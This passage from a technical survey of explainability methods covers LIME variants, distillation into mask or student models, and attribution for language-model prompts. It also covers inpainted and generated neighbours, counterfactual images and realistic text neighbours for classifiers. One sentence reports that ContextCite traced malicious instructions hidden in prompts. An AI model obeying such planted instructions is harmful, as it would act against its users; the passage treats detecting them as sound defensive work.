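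HF-LIME has a similar problem. It gives each feature a total based on the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it. Suppose the score rises linearly with balance, with a slope of 0.02, and the surrogate represents this with one hinge on each side of a threshold. The coefficients are then 0.02 and −0.02, and if the total is a plain sum, balance gets zero. The user could see the effect of balance by reading the hinges themselves, but a surrogate with many hinges is no longer easy to read.

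### Training a mask and a student together

*Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty. Its method, DAX, explains image and sound classifiers by showing the user a mask rather than the student. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how much it matters.

DAX makes its neighbours as LIME does, by hiding superpixels, and uses 6,000 of them per image. It then trains two small neural networks from scratch. The mask network m takes a neighbour z and outputs a mask. The student h takes the neighbour multiplied by that mask and tries to predict the classifier's score s(z). The loss is

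Σ { γ(z) · [s(z) − h(z ⊙ m(z))]² + λ₁ · |m(z)| } + λ₂ · KL

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, γ gives close neighbours more weight, and |m(z)| adds up the values in the mask. Without this penalty, the mask could be 1 everywhere and single out nothing. The KL term measures how much the overall distribution of the student's scores differs from that of the classifier's. To train the mask, DAX needs to know how the score responds to each pixel, and a black box doesn't provide those gradients. The student does, and DAX discards it once the mask is ready.

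A second version of the loss drops both penalties and adds the term [s(z) − h(z ⊙ (1 − m(z)))]², which is meant to make the student predict poorly from only the pixels that the mask leaves out. Minimising that sum would instead train the student to predict well from those pixels, so the term presumably needs a minus sign.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested DAX on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using a convolutional network (ResNet-101) and a vision transformer (ViT). They measured how much the explanation overlapped with the object as outlined by people, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. They also ran the deletion test, where a lower score is better. RISE, a baseline that requires no training, averages many randomly masked images, weighting each by the classifier's score.

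| Method | Overlap, ResNet | Overlap, ViT | Deletion, ResNet | Deletion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX, original loss | 33.3% | 31.4% | 0.318 | 0.326 |
| DAX, new loss | 34.7% | 32.5% | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| DAX, new loss and better segments | 36.9% | 34.1% | 0.298 | 0.302 |
| RISE | 33.7% | 31.1% | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| Occlusion | 29.6% | 28.5% | 0.351 | 0.370 |
| LIME | 29.2% | 26.8% | 0.335 | 0.340 |
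| SHAP | 22.4% | 19.3% | 0.341 | 0.361 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 39.7% | 10.5% | not tested | not tested |

DAX clearly beat LIME, but its lead over RISE was small until it used segments from the Segment Anything Model, a large network that outlines objects. The lead also depended on the settings. With 4,000 neighbours and a smaller weight on the new term, DAX's overlap for the transformer fell to 28.3%, below RISE's. Grad-CAM++, which uses a network's internal feature maps, did best on the convolutional network it was designed for and worst on the transformer.

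Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested distillation separately by training the student alone and then running LIME on the student instead of the classifier. The overlap was 29.1% for ResNet and 26.4% for ViT, almost the same as when LIME queried the classifier directly. Distillation alone did not improve LIME's overlap, so DAX's advantage came from training the mask and the student together.

Overlap with a human outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The clearest example is a test on 73 cough recordings, using a classifier meant to detect COVID-19. DAX's masks overlapped with the coughs by 48%, compared with 42% for RISE and 36% for LIME. Bhattacharya and colleagues count this in DAX's favour, but nobody knew which parts of the recordings the classifier relied on. The deletion test doesn't depend on human outlines, and DAX's lead on that test was narrower but consistent.

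DAX's neighbours show or hide each superpixel as a whole, so its queries don't test how the classifier responds to part of one. The paper also presents pixel-level masks as more precise than LIME's patches, but any detail finer than a superpixel must come from the mask network's own response to colour and texture. The mask is easy to look at, but it is less useful to a user than LIME's coefficients because it doesn't predict how far the score would fall if a region were hidden.

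### Removing parts of a prompt

The teacher can also be a language model, which writes a response instead of choosing a class, as long as there is a number to record. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) examines which sentences in a prompt led a model to write a particular statement. The method deletes random sentences from the prompt and records the probability p that the model would still produce the same statement.

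ContextCite's student is a weighted sum with one term per sentence, fitted by the Lasso to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds suit a weighted sum better than probabilities do because they can take any value. Each sentence is deleted with probability 1/2 and all neighbours count equally in the fit, which makes ContextCite similar to LIME with a very wide kernel. The coefficients therefore describe how the model responds to prompts with about half their sentences missing.

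In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica using 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence prompt. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations. The Lasso can if most of the coefficients are zero, which is plausible here. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the statement's probability, they usually found only a handful. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

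ContextCite was tested with two language models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 altered prompts, its top-ranked sentences mattered at least as much as those found by attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. It also matched or beat removing each sentence in turn, which takes as many runs as there are sentences. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in the prompt, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

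A high coefficient means that a sentence caused the statement, but the sentence may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should give that sentence a high coefficient. To check for support, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the top-ranked sentences and asked whether its own answer followed from them. It judged its answers more accurately this way than when it had the whole prompt.

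Running the deletions on a smaller language model instead of the large one takes less compute, but *AttriBoT (2024)* reports that the attributions become less faithful to the large model as the smaller one shrinks.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use a bigger student to find interactions like the one between "not" and "good". They mask random subsets of the words, record the model's outputs and fit gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They then convert the trees exactly into a list of numbers, one for each set of words T that matters:

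F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · s(S)

The sum runs over every set S of words left in the text, s(S) is the score with only those words present, and n is the number of words. For the two-word review this gives:

| Set of words | F | Share of the variation in the score |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | −0.05 | 3% |
| "not" | 0.25 | 71% |
| "good" and "not" together | −0.15 | 26% |

Multiplying the single-word entries by −2 gives +0.1 and −0.5, LIME's coefficients when all four texts are weighted equally. A linear surrogate has no term for the pair, so more samples can't raise its R² above 0.74 here. Butler and colleagues found the same limit on real texts, where the Lasso stopped improving as they added samples but the trees kept improving. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso.

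Testing every possible interaction would take far too many queries. Boosted trees avoid this by relying on the fact that the smaller subsets of an important interaction are usually important too. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, Butler and colleagues found that removing one feature from an important interaction left another important subset more than 80% of the time. A tree can therefore split first on a word that matters by itself, then look within each branch for other words that matter. If two words had an effect only in combination, splitting on either one first would bring no benefit, and the tree could miss both. In simulations with interactions that lacked this pattern, the trees did worse.

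ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX, the same group's earlier method, but it still needs many. The tests used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masked texts for an input of n words, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review.

The result is also harder to read. About 200 numbers were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy, but F for a pair means that the score moves one way when both words or neither are present and the opposite way when only one is. Few readers could follow 200 statements like that, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single weights. One remedy is to use the student to answer a specific question. They used it to find which words to remove together for the greatest effect, which gives a plain list of words. Removing those words changed the output over 20% more than removing the Lasso's choices.

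### A teacher for a readable predictor

Craig and colleagues want to use distillation to make predictions with a model that people can read, rather than to explain a black box's predictions afterward. Their student is a separate linear model for each query point, and they use the teacher to help fit it.

The teacher's first job is to decide which training examples count as near. For a query point x, example j gets the weight

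Sⱼ ∝ exp(−(t(xⱼ) − t(x))² / v)

where v is the variance of the teacher's predictions over the training data and the weights sum to 1. Two cars are close if the teacher expects similar fuel economy from them, even if one is heavy and new and the other light and old. If the teacher learned from the training data, t(xⱼ) must come from a version that did not see example j.

The teacher's other job is to provide an anchor, an extra data point at x whose outcome is the teacher's own prediction. The student's coefficients β minimise

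½ Σ Sⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ·β)² + μ/(2√n_eff) · (t(x) − x·β)² + λ Σ |βₖ|

The effective sample size is n_eff = 1/ΣSⱼ², so the anchor has more influence when few examples are near. The factor μ is the cross-validation error of a single Lasso fitted to all the training data, divided by the teacher's cross-validation error. If μ is 1 or less, the teacher is no better than the Lasso, and the method returns the Lasso.

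Craig and colleagues illustrate this by predicting the fuel economy of cars from eight features, such as weight and model year. The teacher is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. The cross-validated errors are 12.81 for the Lasso and 6.31 for TabPFN, so μ is 2.03. For a typical car, n_eff is 141, which is 60% of the 235 cars used for training, so the surrogate is only loosely local. With this n_eff, the anchor has a weight of 0.17, about as much as 40 average training cars.

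On the 157 test cars, the mean squared error was 10.81 for the global Lasso, 5.25 for TabPFN (the teacher) and 5.59 for local distillation. This corresponds to a typical error of about 3.3 miles per gallon for the global Lasso, 2.3 for TabPFN and 2.4 for local distillation. Local distillation's coefficients also differ from car to car. The number of cylinders helps predict the fuel economy of the least efficient cars but not of the most efficient, while the global Lasso gives cylinders no weight.

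The method did about as well on 17 datasets of 159 to 4,177 examples. With TabPFN as the teacher, it beat the global Lasso on all 17 and typically recovered 94% of the teacher's advantage. The median gap to the teacher was 0.006 in R². This accuracy is weaker evidence about the coefficients, because the anchor pulls the student towards the teacher at the same point where the test measures the error. With a heavy enough anchor, the student would match the teacher's accuracy almost regardless of its coefficients. The weights do contribute, since using them together with the anchor worked better on most of the datasets than using either one alone.

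### What the coefficients describe

The student is trained mainly on yⱼ, the actual outcome, whereas LIME's student is trained only on the classifier's scores. Suppose a bank's black box gives some applicants lower scores because of their postcode, although postcode has nothing to do with repayment. LIME can detect this because changing the postcode changes the score. A student fitted to repayment records would tend to give postcode no weight, and a refusal letter based on it would leave out a real reason for the decision. The teacher affects the student only through the weights and the anchor, which is too little to reveal such a fault reliably.

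If the bank instead uses the student itself to make decisions, the coefficients are the actual calculation, so no question of fidelity arises. Craig and colleagues intend their method to be used this way, and their formula extends from predicting quantities to classification. But each applicant would have her own formula, so a regulator would have to examine how the formulas are made as well as any single formula.

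The choice of neighbours also limits what the coefficients can reveal. Craig and colleagues ran simulations in which the true function was

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + (2 + x₁ − x₂) · x₃

Raising x₃ by 1 raises f by 4 at (1, −1, 0) but has no effect at (−1, 1, 0). Because f is zero at both points, an accurate teacher makes the same prediction for both, and both get the same neighbours with the same weights. The student therefore finds roughly the average slope at both. In the simulations, the correlation between the fitted and true slopes was between 0.14 and 0.34 for x₃, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the other two features. The same problem would arise with two loan applicants who have the same predicted risk for opposite reasons.

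To show which coefficients to trust, Craig and colleagues refit each student 100 times with random noise in the objective and count how often each feature keeps a non-zero coefficient. They make the noise as large as possible without raising the median prediction error by more than 5%. For one car with average fuel economy, weight kept a non-zero coefficient in all the refits, cylinders in 75% and horsepower in 70%. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small change in one training outcome can change these frequencies only slightly, and that the bound on this change shrinks as n_eff grows.

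In the simulations, keeping only features that survived more than 90% of refits reduced false selections from 7–12 per query point to fewer than 2.5, while retaining 86% to 95% of the features that mattered. The refits hold the weights and the teacher's predictions fixed, so they show how sensitive the coefficients are to noise in the outcomes. A feature that survives every refit may still have been selected because of the choice of neighbours.

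This filter matters most when there are many features. In a study of 536 breast tumours, the task was to predict the activity of the gene BRCA1 from that of 17,322 others. Local distillation had an error of 0.148, against 0.189 for the global Lasso and 0.150 for the teacher. The typical patient's model was linear but used 94 genes, far too many for a doctor to reason about. Only about 15 of those genes appeared in more than 90% of the refits. For at least one patient n_eff was 3, so that model relied on very little data besides the anchor.

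### Explanations in one pass

All these methods fit a new student for each query point. The alternative is to train one network on many inputs so that it outputs an explanation for any of them immediately. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) does this for counterfactuals. It first trains a neural network to copy the classifier over the whole dataset, then freezes the copy and trains a second network to output the smallest change to an input that makes the copy switch class. The size of the change to each feature is that feature's attribution.

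On a toy dataset of two half-moons, the directions of these changes almost always agreed with LIME's coefficients. One would expect this, because the shortest path to a boundary is perpendicular to it, and so is the weight vector of a line fitted to that boundary. The user still receives a short list of numbers, but there are now two networks between the classifier and that list. For example, if the classifier's boundary is the circle of radius 1 and the copy puts it at radius 0.95, the suggested change from (0.5, 0) ends just past (0.95, 0), where the classifier's decision has not changed.

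FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2021) trains a network to output Shapley values. It minimises KernelSHAP's weighted error averaged over many inputs, so training doesn't require precomputed Shapley values as targets. The network can be least accurate for unusual inputs, because the training data contains few like them. Its output is also slower to check than FIMAP's, since a user has to compute some Shapley values with a slower method and compare, whereas a single query to the classifier shows whether FIMAP's suggested change reverses the decision.

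## Do generated images make better neighbours than masked ones?

A student network and a linear surrogate both learn from the scores that the classifier gives to the neighbours, so bad neighbours make both less reliable. Neighbours of a photograph usually contain grey patches or blurred regions, and a fall in the score may be due to the patch rather than the missing object. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) show a photograph that a classifier labels a freight car with a probability of 0.83. Greying out parts of the background cuts this to 0.003, although the car is still in view. When a generative model fills the same kind of gap with plausible scenery, the probability is 0.90.

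They also made 500 LIME neighbours for each of 200 photographs and recorded the classifier's top choice among 1,000 classes. The classifier labelled about a fifth of the grey-patched neighbours as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). Its top choices for the painted neighbours were spread almost evenly across the classes.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) states the objection mathematically. If d hidden causes generate all n features, real inputs satisfy n − d constraints, and splicing together parts of different inputs generally breaks them. For example, the position of a lamp fixes both the highlight on a ball and the shadow beneath it, so a photograph that keeps the highlight but loses the shadow could not be real. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that a model's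 owner can also deceive explanation methods that rely on unrealistic inputs.

How much a grey patch affects a prediction depends on the classifier. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) hid random regions of photographs behind a flat average colour and tested two networks with the same architecture but different training on the results. One network's confidence in the original class soon fell, while the other's stayed high even when the patches covered much of the picture. The second network had been trained on heavily altered images, and Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore blank patches.

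### Painting over the gaps

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in an image with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G differs from LIME only in using an inpainter called DeepFill, instead of a flat colour, to fill the hidden superpixels.

Researchers tested whether inpainting removes objects by cutting the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filling the holes in four ways. A classifier still named the right class for 26.4% of the pictures after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. Blurring and greying out leave the bird's outline, which can help the classifier identify it. Noise leaves the outline too, yet it lowered accuracy more than inpainting did. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a filler has removed the bird cleanly, because the filler may have confused the classifier instead.

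LIME-G's explanations were slightly better than LIME's on 2,000 ordinary photographs. Boxes drawn around the highlighted regions missed the object 26.6% of the time for LIME-G and 28.1% for LIME. On the deletion test, where lower is better, LIME-G scored 0.117 and LIME 0.136. The deletion result is stronger than it looks because the test would normally favour LIME. It blanks out pixels with a constant value, so its images resemble LIME's neighbours more than LIME-G's.

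Inpainters do badly when too much of the picture is missing. An earlier method, FIDO-CA, kept the object and used DeepFill to paint everything else, and Agarwal and Nguyen found feathers and beaks in the resulting backgrounds. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports artefacts from another type of generator when 90% of the pixels were missing. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint regions as the classifier's second choice of class. It repaints at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. LIME hides half the superpixels on average, so many of its neighbours are missing about as much as an inpainter can fill well.

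### A better inpainter that repaints the object

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and called the method LILI. One of their photographs shows a sticking plaster that the classifier recognises. LILI's explanation ranked the plaster first, but LIME's did not with any of the eight flat fillers they tried, which included black and the average colour of the surrounding superpixels.

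A good inpainter can also restore the object it was meant to remove. Superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object outside the hidden region, and in a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa rebuilt the fruit from this rim. LILI therefore enlarges each superpixel's mask by a few pixels before inpainting, which makes the rose hips disappear. But the enlarged masks overlap neighbouring superpixels, so each coefficient includes some of the effect of the strip around its superpixel.

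Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network, Inception-v3, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The distance compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for real images with the same quantities, μ_g and Σ_g, for generated ones:

d² = ‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½)

For a single number per image, this reduces to (μ − μ_g)² + (σ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. It is zero when the means and standard deviations are equal. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with five neighbours of each.

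They judged the explanations on 100 photographs with a saliency metric, which crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the top-ranked regions, stretches the crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. If the crop covers a share a of the image and its class gets probability p, the score is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p). Lower scores are better, and a small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. To measure stability, they repeated each explanation ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the last three columns below, the masks for LIME-G and LILI are enlarged by 5 pixels.

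| Method | Fréchet distance | Saliency score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G, DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.65 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LILI, LaMa | 6.7 | −1.73 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

The Fréchet distances are computed with Inception-v3, which is also the architecture of the classifier being explained. They therefore indicate whether the neighbours look ordinary to that kind of network, but reveal little about how they would look to a person or a different classifier. A set of unaltered photographs would score about zero, so an inpainter that repaints the rose hips improves its distance while failing at its task. The distance also predicts explanation quality poorly. DeepFill's neighbours were much further from real images than those made with flat patches, yet LIME-G's saliency score was no worse than LIME's.

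LILI's best saliency score was −1.82, with masks enlarged by 3 pixels. At equal confidence, that score corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller than LIME's. This advantage is modest compared with the variation between photographs, and it comes from the best of four mask sizes that Lindl and colleagues compared on the same 100 photographs. Most of the gain came from the inpainter, since LILI scored −1.77 with no enlargement. Enlarging the masks by 8 pixels, as in their examples of successful removal, gave LILI's worst average, −1.69.

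The two groups disagree on stability. Agarwal and Nguyen found LIME-G more consistent than LIME over repeated runs, although LIME was steadier on birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues found LIME the most consistent, but they used a different classifier and measure of agreement, so neither result refutes the other. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because a grey superpixel always looks the same, whereas the painted content depends on what else is hidden. A surrogate with one coefficient per superpixel can't represent that dependence.

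Diffusion models fill in images more convincingly than LaMa, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies photorealistic inpainting to pictures of wildlife habitats. But LIME needs about 1,000 neighbours per explanation, and Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because it is fast. A remedy that needs less computation is to keep the patches and reduce the influence of strange images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) does this by adjusting the scores according to how normal each altered image looks. This helps only if enough of the patched images look normal.

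### Sampling in a latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. The set of possible lists is called the latent space. Because the networks learn from real data, decoding a slightly altered list should give a realistic neighbour.

*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019), a method for tables, uses only the encoder. It draws neighbours from a normal distribution, encodes them, discards those whose codes are far from the query point's and weights the rest by closeness. The classifier therefore still scores implausible records, and the encoder can give them codes close to the query point's. Suppose two features are almost equal throughout the training data and the encoder keeps only their average. For a query point at (0, 0), the neighbour (3, −3) also has an average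 of 0, so it gets full weight even though nothing like it occurs in the data.

On three medical datasets with 155 to 699 patients, ALIME's surrogates fitted the classifier better than LIME's, and their coefficients varied less over ten runs. The stability test used one randomly chosen patient at a time, which is weak evidence for the method as a whole.

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* does use the decoder. In that paper, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train an autoencoder whose latent numbers fall into two groups: factors α that should affect the classifier's output Y, and factors β that capture everything else. Training maximises

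I(α; Y) + λ · D

Here D measures how well the decoded images match the real data. I is the mutual information, or how much α reveals about the class. It is zero if the classifier's output doesn't depend on α, and one bit if α alone determines the output and the two classes are equally likely.

The explanation of a classifier of handwritten threes and eights used one α factor and seven β factors. Varying the α factor opened and closed the loops that distinguish the digits, and the class changed too. The β factors altered style, such as slant and thickness, without affecting the class. Superpixels can't separate these properties, because the shape and thickness of a stroke occupy the same pixels. With pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomising an α factor substantially lowered the classifier's accuracy, while randomising a β factor hardly changed it.

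The explanation depends on λ. For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, a small λ makes both α factors point in nearly the same direction, while a larger one separates them. Training also needs the classifier's gradients, so queries alone aren't enough. More fundamentally, the decoder can vary only what it has learned to draw. If it blurs the small identification codes on scanned pages, no factor will represent them, and the explanation won't show that a classifier relies on them.

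### Neighbours that respect causes

For tables, an explicit causal model can replace a latent space. In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) give the example of a 24-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. LIME may generate a neighbour who has a doctorate but is still 24. Their method, CALIME, first infers from data which features cause which others. To make a neighbour, it draws new values for features without causes, such as age. It then uses regression models to update the features that depend on them, such as education, so education can't change unless age does.

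CALIME's neighbours were closer to real records than LIME's on all four datasets in the main comparison. Its surrogates also fitted better, but R² rose unevenly, from 0.49 to 0.68 on wine data and only from 0.657 to 0.661 on banknotes. As in the tests of ABLE, each method computed R² on its own neighbours, which may account for some of the gain. F-LIME, which generates table rows with a neural network but no causal model, came close to CALIME on two of the datasets.

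CALIME took about ten times as long as LIME and handles only continuous features. With four or fewer features, it was no more stable than LIME, and sometimes less stable. It was also much less stable in later tests by Khadka and colleagues.

Causal sampling can also lead an explanation to credit the wrong feature. If education changes only when age does, few of the sampled neighbours separate the effects of the two. A bank's model might use education and ignore age, yet a surrogate fitted to these neighbours could give much of the weight to age.

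### Counterfactual images

Generators can also produce the explanation instead of the neighbours. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and creates new ones by starting with noise and removing it step by step. To make a counterfactual, DiME adds noise to a photograph, then removes it while using the classifier's gradients to push the image towards another class. The classifier was trained on clean images but the intermediate images are noisy, so at every step DiME runs a full denoising process to get a clean image for the classifier. This is slow, and faster successors use rougher estimates of the clean image.

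In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for relying on separate classifiers that must work on noisy images. Their method lets a user switch named concepts on and off while the image is being generated. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead confines the edits to regions selected using the classifier's gradients.

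*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long cleaning process. It mixes the image with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40 and keeps the noise at that level. In each round, a generator predicts a clean image in one step, the classifier scores it, and FiRe uses the gradient to adjust the noisy version. It stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, or after 15 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues tested the methods on adding or removing a smile in portraits and on removing a pacemaker from chest X-rays. ACE, another of the methods, starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the change look natural.

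| Method | Portraits: Fréchet distance | Portraits: other attributes changed | Portraits: class switched | X-rays: Fréchet distance | X-rays: class switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% | 51.7 | 97.7% |
| ACE | 3.2 | 1.56 | 95.0% | not tested | not tested |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 | 1.41 | 99.4% | 22.0 | 100% |
| FiRe | 2.0 | 1.22 | 99.9% | 17.4 | 100% |

On smaller portraits, FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time. But its generator first needed 20.4 hours of training on four GPUs, while MaskDiME needs no training of its own. Counting elapsed time alone, FiRe would be faster overall only after roughly 96,000 images.

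FiRe's edits are compact partly by design. It finds the pixels with the largest gradients, keeps only the largest connected patch of them, and leaves the image unchanged outside a slightly enlarged version of that patch. If a classifier judged smiles by both the eyes and the mouth, a single counterfactual could show only one of them unless the patch covered both.

Realistic images can also hide a classifier's weakness. Laugel and colleagues altered images of nines without a generator and found that a little noise could change the classifier's decision. A diffusion model tends to remove such noise, so its counterfactuals are more useful for learning what the classifier recognises as a smile, but less useful for testing whether it is easy to fool.

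### The classifier or the data

Realistic neighbours show how a classifier behaves on inputs it could plausibly receive, but the explanation also depends on what the generator has learned. If LIME-G hid the snow that Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relied on, a good inpainter would probably paint more snow, so the score would hardly change and the explanation would miss the feature that decided the class. A grey patch would remove the snow, but the patch itself might affect the score. Blücher and colleagues describe a related effect, in which inpainted content shifts the score towards whatever class it resembles.

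With Shapley values, the difference can be calculated exactly. Suppose the score is just x₁, and x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. At the query point (1, 1), replacing absent features without regard to the correlation gives attributions of (1, 0). Realistic replacement takes the correlation into account, so when only x₂ = 1 is known, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8. Adding x₂ first therefore raises the expected score by 0.8, and adding it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.4, so the attributions are (0.6, 0.4) even though the classifier doesn't use x₂.

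In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that either answer can be right, depending on the purpose. An applicant who wants to change a bank's decision needs to know which features the model uses. Using records from a lending site, Chen and colleagues set applicants' features to their average values in order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking ignored correlations between features. The test also changes features without regard to these correlations, which favours that ranking, but changing x₂ still has no effect on a model that uses only x₁.

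For biological discovery, the model matters less than the process that generated the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Realistic replacement recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit within each group. Realistic replacement can also help detect bias, since a sensitive feature that developers left out of a model can still get credit if the model relies on features correlated with it.

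Realistic replacement usually requires a generator, because real records rarely match closely enough. Yeh and colleagues note that with continuous features, often no other record shares even one of the query point's exact values. Knowing any single feature then identifies the query point, and every feature gets equal credit whatever the classifier does. But the generator is what Sarpong and Commey call "an additional model whose own validity must be verified". Looking at the generated neighbours will show whether it has painted a removed rose hip back in. Repeating the explanation with a flat filler is another check, because if a region matters under only one filler, the filler may be responsible.

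## Can language models write good neighbours for text?

Text has no equivalent of a flat filler, because a gap in a sentence changes how the remaining words read. LIME deletes words and closes the gap, and some classifiers get no usable information from the damaged sentences.

Suppose a classifier scores how likely a sentence is to be ungrammatical and is always right. It gives "The cats sleeps" a score of 1. Deleting words can only produce "cats sleeps", "The sleeps", "The cats", single words or an empty text, and none of these is a grammatical sentence. Every neighbour scores 1, so all of LIME's coefficients are zero.

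Replacing words can locate the error. "The cats slept" and "The cat sleeps" are both correct, while "Those cats sleeps" is still wrong. If we replace every combination of words and choose words that correct the sentence whenever possible, the sentence stays wrong only when both "cats" and "sleeps" remain. A surrogate that weights these neighbours equally then gives each of those words 0.5 and gives "The" zero. But neighbours like "The dogs sleeps" would make the surrogate flat again, so the explanation depends on how a method chooses the new words.

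### Sentences from an autoencoder

Deleting words also produces few neighbours when the text is short (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021, *XPROAX*). A review made up of four different words has only 16 versions, including the original and the empty text.

The xspells method avoids both problems by decoding new sentences from random points near the text's encoding in an autoencoder's latent space. It then fits a decision tree to these points and uses the tree to pick example sentences from each class. The user sees these examples and their most common words.

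In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) tried xspells on the restaurant review "the desserts were very bland", which a neural network had classified as negative. The examples for the negative class included "the carrot was a average", and the most common words were "within", "num" and "days". Random points in a high-dimensional latent space are often too far from the query point to be informative.

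Cai and colleagues' own method, called XPROAX in some of their papers and XPROA in others, searches towards the decision boundary instead:

1. It finds the 20 closest real texts that the classifier puts in the other class.
2. It draws two of them at random and decodes points on the straight line between their codes, keeping the points that the classifier still puts in the other class.
3. It decodes points on the line from each of these to the query text. The class changes somewhere along this line, so the points fall on both sides of the boundary.
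4. It replaces the starting texts with the closest texts of the other class found so far, and repeats the search until it stops finding closer ones.

The points between two codes p and q are

zᵢ = p + i · (q − p)/(s + 1), for i = 0, 1, …, s

where s is 10 in the tests. (The 2023 paper prints the difference as p − q, which would lead away from q.) The closest texts from each class become the neighbours, and the surrogate is a weighted sum with a term for every word in them, including words that the original text doesn't contain.

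For the dessert review, these extra words exposed a fault in the classifier. "Sausage" and "rooms" were among the influential words, although neither expresses an opinion. The classifier labelled "the sausage were very good" as negative. It gave "the rooms were very good" a positive score of only 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the same sentence about desserts. Cai and colleagues checked a sample of 20,000 training texts and found that both words were rare and appeared mostly in negative reviews. Deleting words from the dessert review could not have revealed this fault, because neither word is in it.

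### Editing real texts

The autoencoder is a black box itself, so a user can't tell why it wrote a particular neighbour. XPROB, which the 2023 paper also introduces, replaces the autoencoder with word counts. It starts with 80 real texts from the other class and inserts words from the query text one at a time, which gradually turns each starting text into something like the original. For each word w, it picks the edit with the highest value of

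P(w | word before) · P(w | word after) / eʳ

where r is the number of words that w replaces. The probabilities come from counting adjacent words in a corpus of 20,000 texts.

For example, suppose XPROB is adding "bland" to "the desserts were great", and "bland" follows "were" in 2% of the texts that contain "were" and is the last word in 0.5% of texts. Replacing "great" with "bland" then scores 0.02 × 0.005 / e, or about 0.000037. Putting "bland" in front of "great" scores 0.000001, because "bland great" never occurs and XPROB uses a tiny probability in place of zero. Between these two edits, XPROB would choose "the desserts were bland".

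XPROB uses only one word of context on either side, so its neighbours aren't guaranteed to be grammatical. Its neighbours for the dessert review included "desserts were the very bland" and "the were very excellent desserts", so they would be of little use for explaining a grammar classifier.

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, compared these methods on two classifiers and two sets of reviews. The figures below are for BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews. To measure the drop in confidence, they edited each review according to its explanation, removing words that supported the decision and inserting words that opposed it.

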